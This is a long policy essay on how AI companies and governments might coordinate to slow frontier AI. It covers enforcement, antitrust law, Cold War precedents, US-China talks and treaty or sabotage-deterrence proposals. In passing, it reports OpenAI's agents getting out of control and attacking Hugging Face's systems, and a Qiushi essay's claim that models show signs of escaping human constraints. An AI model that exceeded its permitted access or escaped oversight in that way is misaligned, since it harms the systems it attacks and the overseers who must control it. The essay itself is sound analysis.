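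No one currently has the authority to punish an American company for breaking a promise to its rivals to slow down. Embedded evaluators can only report what they find. The White House accord could lead to stronger measures, since its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. President Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord. Its six companies now have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, but this requirement does not itself penalize a company for ignoring the auditors.

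No government stands above countries to fine them for breaking a treaty. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council has punished smaller countries over nuclear weapons, but slowly. An exile group revealed a secret Iranian enrichment plant in 2002, and the Council first imposed sanctions at the end of 2006. North Korea's case was worse, because it tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium.

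The lag in the formula therefore has to include the time it takes to agree on a response. Chips could make the response automatic if they needed a new license every few weeks and stopped working without one. That would give whoever issues the licenses the power to switch off another country's AI, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. The parties would also need a way to deal with ambiguous evidence, because punishing an innocent company over a false alarm could wreck the agreement just as a breach could. An inspection at short notice would be a sensible first response. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so they could act without first proving another breach.

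## Competition law and the risk of a cartel

An agreement to slow AI development is more likely to hold if it has a clear limit, inspections and penalties for cheating, but those terms would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an illegal deal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls this "the real quagmire" and thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause.

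### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

Suppose two bakeries each sell 100 loaves a day at $3. They agree to bake only 80 each, and the price rises to $4. Each now takes in $320 a day instead of $300 and spends less on flour, even though the owners never discussed prices. Courts therefore treat an agreement to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices.

AI companies that slowed down together could sell as many subscriptions as before while spending less on research. Subscribers would pay the same price for a weaker model than competition would have produced.

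Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn price fixing, market sharing and output limits *per se*, so companies can't defend such an agreement by pointing to its benefits. They assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

AI companies would much rather face the rule of reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts have sometimes applied this rule to output limits when the type of arrangement was new to them, or when the product couldn't exist without cooperation. College football is an example of the second case, since teams can't play without agreeing on rules. AI companies can build models without each other's help, so they could only argue that courts have little experience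 with their type of arrangement.

The legal risk also depends on the design. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on a type of model after one of them fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. The risk is low because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause together. A court might well condemn this *per se*.
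- Each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if anyone's model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops its rivals' work.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it don't violate competition law.

Anthropic's six-week delay was its own decision, so it carries little legal risk.

### The smog case

In 1955, American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls, an arrangement that seemed to serve the public, much like AI companies sharing safety research. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using such cooperation to hold back pollution controls. According to Pop History Dig, the alleged conspiracy lasted from 1953 to 1969.

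The carmakers had little reason to compete over pollution controls. A device raised the price of a car without giving its buyer cleaner air than anyone else. If one company showed that a device worked, regulators could require every company to install it. Each company was therefore better off if nobody went first, and sharing patents removed most of the remaining reward for going first.

In early 1964, the carmakers told California that exhaust controls wouldn't be ready before the 1967 models. In June, the state approved four devices from outside firms, including W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, whose systems the carmakers had rejected. The approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers met the earlier date with their own systems. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* reported the government's claim that they had acted only because outsiders had developed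 similar devices.

The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. AI companies now make a similar argument about safety research.

No court decided whether the conspiracy existed. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). After eight months of negotiation, the companies settled in October 1969 without admitting liability or paying a fine. States and cities objected because they hoped a trial would produce a judgment they could use to claim damages. In one of the private lawsuits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The case is therefore good evidence of how a research agreement could hide a cartel, but not of how much extra smog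 this agreement caused.

The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1981, the Justice Department agreed to let it lapse, but a judge blocked this because the department had skipped the required public procedure. The looser replacement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), still banned agreements to delay pollution controls but explicitly allowed joint research on them.

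An agreement among AI companies would delay the product rather than the safety equipment. But if the companies also wrote common safety standards, they could repeat what the carmakers allegedly did. For example, if one company developed a demanding test for deceptive models, all of them might prefer to tell regulators that no such test was ready.

### Safety as a defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to bar its members from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers who had to bid against each other would cut corners and make buildings and bridges dangerous.

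In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the justices didn't need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. Courts couldn't make an exception for an industry that considered itself too dangerous to compete. The ruling limits what companies can argue even under the rule of reason.

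Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale. The companies might do better with an argument about output, that a slowdown would give customers more in the long run because an accident or a ban could set the whole industry back by years. They would have to show how likely such an accident is, though, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

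Congress has been friendlier to joint research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, passed three years before the chip consortium Sematech began, requires judges to apply the rule of reason to research joint ventures. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case normally receive three times their losses, but they can recover only their actual losses if the partners in a venture have notified the government. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

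AI companies could probably use this law to design safety tests together and share the results. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators.

The 1984 law doesn't protect pacing, since it excludes agreements that restrict how members supply their products and most agreements that restrict their research outside the venture. Felstead proposes an exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review.

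### The lawsuit against four AI companies

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the four plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to a slowdown that makes subscriptions less valuable.

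They object to companies replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. They rely on Amodei's essay of 12 September, the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day, and the employees' statement from July. But the Supreme Court has held that competitors don't break the law merely by behaving alike, and none of the replies named a limit or a date. Any commitments made in the discussions behind the proposals that Altman later presented to his staff might be more useful to the plaintiffs.

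The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Since OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing better models that autumn, the companies' best defense may be that they haven't slowed down.

The damages could be large. If 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month and the slowdown made the service worth 5% less for a year, they would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $360 million. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December, and a court often takes many months just to decide whether a case like this can go ahead.

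### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei had anticipated this problem in his essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" to begin.

OpenAI can invite evaluators, publish its test results and pause its own training without anyone's permission. An agreement with Anthropic on a common limit is much riskier under competition law, and a waiver that covered only conversations wouldn't protect it.

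Three days after Amodei's essay, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson called this his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He feared that regulation would keep newcomers out, and that the exemption would then let the established companies stop competing.

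The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond the waiver in Amodei's essay.

Congress is divided over exempting AI companies from antitrust law. Senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate outside the antitrust laws.

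In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which includes antitrust experts' answers on whether coordinated slowdowns need special protection. Most rejected a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that letting regulators weigh safety against competition might conflict with the *Professional Engineers* ruling and would invite other industries to seek the same treatment for their own good causes. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and didn't name them beside their answers, so the survey offers informed opinions but doesn't measure what the profession thinks.

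Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They propose structuring the companies' safety talks properly until Washington has "real leadership". Trade associations already have ways to do this under existing law. A competition lawyer attends each meeting and stops any talk of prices or release dates, and a neutral party collects sensitive figures and shares only totals. Such rules work well for exchanging safety tests, but they can't make a joint speed limit legal, because the limit itself is the legal problem.

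### Four legal routes

Companies that want to cooperate without a blanket exemption have several options. The times below are rough and come mostly from past cases.

| Route | What it could permit | How long it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Common tests and safety standards | One to three years | Members can use a standard to exclude a rival |
| Business review letter | A specific plan that the companies describe to the Justice Department | Usually months, but days in an emergency | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
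| Government-supervised agreement | Joint action for national defense, possibly including a pause | About five months in 2020 | The president has to want it |
| Statute | Anything Congress allows or requires | Often years | Congress has to agree, and the law may soon be out of date |

Standards bodies are useful because engineers and competition lawyers know how they work, but companies can misuse them against rivals. In 1971, employees of a company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device helped produce a letter from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe. The company's salesmen showed the letter to customers, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. The 1984 law's protection for standards bodies doesn't extend to the companies that take part in them.

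In a business review, the Justice Department can say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Felstead thinks companies may avoid asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried. The department can be fast if it wants to. In April 2020, it took only days to clear a plan by medical suppliers to distribute protective equipment together.

The FTC and the Justice Department could also help many companies at once by publishing general guidelines. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* called on them to clarify their position on AI collaboration. In December 2024 they withdrew their existing guidelines, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. The old guidelines wouldn't have helped much with pacing. Under them, the agencies presumed that joint research was harmless if at least three independent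 competitors were doing similar work, but a pause works well only if no such competitor is left outside it.

Government-supervised agreements rely on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Section 708 is the only existing route that could plausibly cover a joint pause, but an administration that calls the companies' request an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to offer it.

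A new statute could reduce the antitrust risk the most. In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyberattacks from antitrust law, about four years after the House first took up a similar bill. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an equivalent for AI that would protect exchanges of "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. This would cover warnings about a dangerous model, but it isn't clear that it would cover a promise to stop training one. A law requiring companies to stop training at a certain threshold would avoid this question.

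### Europe

European law is at least as strict about pacing. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty specifically bans agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in a case that closely resembles the American one of 1969. The two companies and Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel, had agreed on the size of the tanks for a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. The Commission said that their agreement on a common filler neck for the tanks was fine.

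Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition. A joint testing program could meet these conditions. A limit on the pace of development would have trouble meeting the last one, because AI companies compete in large part on the quality of their models.

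The EU also exempts many joint research agreements automatically, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%. The leading AI companies would probably exceed that together. They have less need of an agreement on safety tests, because the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

### Does pacing protect the leading companies?

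Ferguson's objection is stronger against some rules than others. A rule that costs every developer the same amount protects the leaders, even if nobody intended it to. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, the bill would be 0.05% of sales for a company with OpenAI's recent revenue of about $40 billion a year, and 20% for a startup with sales of $100 million.

A limit on model capability at first lets trailing companies catch up. But a newcomer with a much better training method would have to stop at the same limit, even if it could otherwise have overtaken everyone. Customers would then have less reason to leave the companies they already use.

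The leaders could also profit without keeping anyone out. OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a quarter, and a slower race might let it spend less. Companies would gain from slowing down together whether the danger is real or only a pretext, so the public can learn little about a company's motives from its support for pacing.

The usual cure for a cartel is a newcomer who ignores it, as the outside firms did in California. A pacing agreement can't leave that door open, because a newcomer who builds a more dangerous model is exactly what it is meant to prevent. It would need other protections against abuse:

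- An outside body sets the limit and decides when to raise it.
- Companies give their plans and test results to an auditor, never to each other.
- The agreement covers dangerous capabilities and leaves companies free to compete on prices, customers and everything else.
- Safety standards are a minimum. Any company may exceed them and tell regulators that it can.
- Small developers have few duties until their models approach the limit.
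- Companies license jointly developed safety tools to anyone for free, as the carmakers had to do with their shared patents.
- The agreement expires unless someone other than the companies renews it.

If companies send their results only to an auditor, each has to take the auditor's word that its rivals are complying. But this also keeps them from seeing exactly how close the race is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that can make companies less careful.

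## Coordination between the United States and China

Congress could order American companies to slow down, or let them agree to do so, but Chinese companies wouldn't have to follow. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months, so the United States couldn't slow down alone for long without losing it.

President Trump objected to a slowdown on these grounds on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but didn't say what kind.

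### When precautions look like preparations

Suppose the US government, worried about theft, moves the best American models to a guarded data center on a military base. A Chinese intelligence officer sees soldiers and concrete and reports that the Americans are building a weapon, so China builds a guarded data center too. American analysts find it in satellite images and decide they were right to worry. Neither country was planning an attack, but both are now more afraid and work faster.

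The United States and China face what political scientists call a security dilemma. Governments can count each other's soldiers and chips but can't know each other's intentions, so they tend to plan for the worst.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied arms races in the 1930s, described the process with equations. In a simplified version, two countries put effort *x* and *y* into a race:

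*x* = *g* + *ry*
*y* = *h* + *rx*

Here *g* and *h* are the efforts each country would make if it had no rival, and *r* is how strongly each responds to the other's effort. If *g* and *h* are both 10 and *r* is 0.5, each country's effort settles at 20. If *r* is 0.8, each settles at 50, even though *g* and *h* are unchanged. As *r* approaches 1, the effort grows without limit.

The equations also describe a slowdown. If *r* is 0.5 and the United States becomes more cautious, so that its *g* falls from 10 to 5, American effort drops from 20 to 13.3 and Chinese effort drops from 20 to 16.7, even without an agreement. People who call an American slowdown a gift to China assume that China wouldn't slow down in response. In the short run they may be mostly right, because a shortage of chips probably holds Chinese developers back more than a lack of motivation does.

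### The plan for common ownership of atomic energy

The United States and the Soviet Union had a chance to prevent their arms race before it began. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department began working out how to control atomic energy. Its technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

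The advisers concluded that it would not be enough for every country to promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check its nuclear plants. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended, and the owner could change its mind. Countries would compete to get ahead in the permitted work because it would bring them closer to a bomb. Few good physicists would want to police other people's research, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they inspected.

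The advisers proposed an international Atomic Development Authority instead. It would control the world's uranium mines, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do its own research. Countries could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, other countries would still have plants on theirs.

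Common ownership would make cheating much easier to recognize. Finding a national uranium plant doesn't prove a violation if countries may run such plants for peaceful purposes, but it does if only the Authority may run them.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violations that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. Acheson thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

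Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb first, destroy existing bombs within three months and discuss controls later. The United States would have had to give up its bombs in return for a promise. In July, while the talks continued, it tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

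### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have worked. In *The Winning Weapon* (1980), Gregg Herken stresses American overconfidence. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, and a government that expects such a long monopoly has little reason to compromise. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

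David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) casts doubt on whether any American concession would have been enough. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the UN vote. In the 1970s, Barton Bernstein argued that neither government was willing to take the risks that an agreement would have required.

The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to let foreigners survey their uranium and stop their own program while the Americans still had bombs. If the agreement had then collapsed, the United States would have been ahead and known much more about its rival. Gromyko's plan reversed the order, which put the risk on the Americans.

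The American advisers had also drawn the line between safe and dangerous work partly by assuming that plants could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it unsuitable for bombs. Scientists soon warned that this gave only limited protection. AI treaties that allow training below a certain amount of computing power depend on a similar line, which keeps moving as training methods improve.

### An alert channel for AI incidents

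American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, but regular talks didn't follow. They tried again in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI within their trade negotiations for the first time. After a three-day summit in Washington, they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with another meeting due by November. They also promised to work on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the smaller steps were worthwhile.

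Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that link in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how dangerous it was for messages between their leaders to take hours. "Super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

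It isn't clear which AI incidents would require a message, or what the message would have to contain. After the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report any nuclear accident likely to spread dangerous radiation across a border, including when and where it happened. An AI version could require each country to warn the other when one of its models gets out of control and attacks foreign systems, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. Without such a rule, officials may prefer to keep quiet about an embarrassing accident.

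Communication channels also work only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

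### What came out of Shenzhen

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next round to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. The speech appears in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a longer version, adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

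Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, Euronews reported that Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But the next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

The only specific result concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule covers more cases than the second. It would apply to a drone that picks its own target, but the second probably would not, because few generals would call a single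 drone strike a major action.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions or an exchange of testing methods. A week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding does extend a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

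### Chip controls during the talks

A new American rule took effect on the day the presidents met. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to chips they couldn't import.

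Bessent sees no conflict between competing over chips and agreeing on safety, but others expect export controls to make agreement harder. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs will test the détente.

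The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few Nvidia H200s, the best chips they can buy with a license, while they try to build a domestic supply. He thinks they are many years behind. If he is wrong, the United States will lose both its lead and the ability to use the factories to count and track Chinese chips.

### A warning in the Communist Party's journal

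Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI. 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

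The essay weakens the claim that China's leaders don't take the danger seriously, but it isn't an offer to slow down, and it may not represent government policy. 青原 blames export controls for reducing trust and delaying joint risk assessments and talks on military AI. Chinese companies are also open about their ambitions. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

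A follow-up article in Qiushi, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief to build trust. This might help officials get to know each other, but neither government would learn from cooperating on flood forecasts whether the other would let inspectors into a data center. The article also proposes sharing tools for finding risks and tracing software flaws, which is more relevant to shared safety oversight.

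### Amodei's rungs of agreement

According to ABC News, Amodei's September essay described several levels of agreement with authoritarian governments, from easiest to hardest. Each harder level would do more for safety but would also require the parties to see more of each other's work.

**Banning plainly dangerous uses.** The countries would agree, for example, not to use AI to make biological weapons and to stop their companies' models from helping others do so. Each government already has a reason to want this, because terrorists could use either country's models against both. Checking the models is fairly easy. American experts can download and test China's open models, and Chinese experts can test American models by prompting them. But anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards, so China might have to restrict open releases, which its companies rely on. Checking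 whether a government itself is making biological weapons would be as hard as it has been under the Biological Weapons Convention.

A ban on AI cyberattacks would be harder to agree on, since both governments use hacking to spy. Bessent has called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous", but a ban would also bind American intelligence agencies.

**Testing before release.** The countries would test their models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. They would need common tests and a common definition of failure. The best tests are sensitive, because a list of the laboratory skills that amateurs lack would show a weapon-maker what to learn. Each country could keep its test questions secret but share its methods and let the other's experts watch. Testing before release would not cover models that a company or an army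 uses only internally.

Amodei thinks that a speed limit slowing self-improving AI from extremely fast to only somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". The arithmetic supports him if both countries comply. Suppose China is nine months behind and both countries slow to two thirds of their present pace. The gap in capability stays the same, but China would need 13.5 months instead of nine to reach the current US level.

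China might refuse a speed limit because it would keep China in second place, much as Baruch's plan would have stopped the Soviets before they had a bomb. A ceiling on capability would let China catch up, so the United States would like it less. The missile limits that Amodei cites as a precedent were ceilings, and the Soviet Union accepted the first of them in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. China might accept a speed limit if it got something in return, such as more chips for hospitals and factories, subject to inspection.

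A speed limit would also be the hardest measure to check. METR's evaluators could give only a wide range for the speedup at Anthropic, even though the company had invited them. American inspectors in a Chinese laboratory would get far less help. A fixed waiting period before a new model may work on its successor would be easier to define, but someone would still have to check that no such work was happening in secret.

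Cold War governments had to limit their arms agreements to what they could check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them. They left out underground tests, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, and underground testing continued for decades. By the same logic, an AI agreement signed soon would probably cover released models but not research inside companies, where recursive self-improvement takes place.

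### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulators enforce them. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell chips to those countries.

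Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. When it downgraded Mexico's rating in 2021, Mexican airlines had a strong reason to want better regulators, because they couldn't add new routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating more than two years later.

Certification would let China and the United States keep different laws, which matters because Qiushi opposes forcing one regulatory model on everyone. Both countries already accept a similar arrangement in finance. They belong to the Financial Action Task Force, whose members assess each other's anti-money-laundering rules, and it has evaluated both countries.

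The threat of losing trade works much better against Mexico than against either of the two biggest economies. If the organization refused to certify China, the other members would have to give up a huge range of Chinese goods, since AI will soon help make most of them. To avoid that, they might decide that China had passed. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could move its riskiest research to the army.

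### A treaty to stop the most advanced work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the most advanced AI training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of all but the smallest groups of AI chips. It would also restrict research into better training methods, because those methods would undermine the limit. Enforcement would include sting operations against chip smugglers.

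A halt to AI development is easier to verify than a limit on its pace, because any large training run would be a violation. The Acheson-Lilienthal report applied the same reasoning to uranium plants. A halt would also keep China from catching up and the United States from extending its lead, so the argument over who gains from the pace would matter less.

But the treaty would require far more of both governments than anything they have discussed. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is still up to 100 times the treaty's limit. Companies would therefore have to stop training the kind of model they now sell. No government would agree to that unless it thought the danger was extreme. A serious accident might persuade both, but negotiators would need to have a workable text ready by then.

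### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that if one country seemed about to gain control over all others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying on it, then corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply with malware and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Knowing this, no country would make the attempt. The paper's term for this arrangement is mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

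A country can sabotage a rival's data centers without trusting the rival or placing inspectors in its buildings, and data centers are hard to hide or defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that countries make deterrence by sabotage more stable, for example by building data centers far from cities and making clear what would provoke an attack.

This version of deterrence is harder to apply than nuclear deterrence because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while nobody can say at which point AI research becomes a bid for domination. If China set the threshold at full recursive self-improvement, its spies would have to measure from outside the labs something that METR found hard to measure even from inside. China might then attack too late to succeed, or too early and risk starting a war over an ordinary product.

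Sabotage may also become less effective. A country could spread its chips over many sites or copy its model weights, so destroying one data center would set it back only a few months. A country that expected sabotage would also guard its research more closely, making the research look more like a weapons program. Accidents would add to the danger, because an engineer might not be able to tell whether a training run failed because of a software fault or an attack. The new incident channel could help with this if each side believed what the other told it.

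### Can a lead buy the time instead?

Many people in Washington would rather stay ahead of China than rely on an agreement with it. A country with a nine-month lead can stop for six months to work on safety and still be first, even if its rival keeps going, so it doesn't need inspectors to check that the rival has paused too. Chip controls can lengthen the lead without China's consent. A treaty would mean trusting a government that might hide a violation for years, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

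A lead can also help secure an agreement. In 1979, NATO decided to put new missiles in Europe while offering the Soviets talks about removing them. In 1987, the two sides agreed to scrap that whole class of missile. Supporters of American pressure say the Soviets gave up their missiles because they couldn't stop the American deployment, although Mikhail Gorbachev, a far more flexible leader, had also come to power. China would have more reason to accept limits if it expected to lose the race.

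The weakness in this argument is that the top American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stopped for six months would fall behind its domestic rivals long before China caught up. Anthropic's six-week delay is about the longest a leading company has risked so far. The national lead adds safety only if the United States uses the time for safety work, which would require a law or an agreement among its companies. Trump opposes slowing down precisely because he wants to keep the lead.

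A lead can also disappear quickly. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model would erase much of the country's lead in a day. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945 and expected it to last much longer than it did. When the monopoly ended, the United States had neither international control of atomic weapons nor a way to stop the Soviet program.

The current lead would probably cover only part of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research, and the United States would need China's agreement for the rest. Chip controls may lengthen the lead, but if 青原 is right about their effect on trust, they also make that agreement harder to get.
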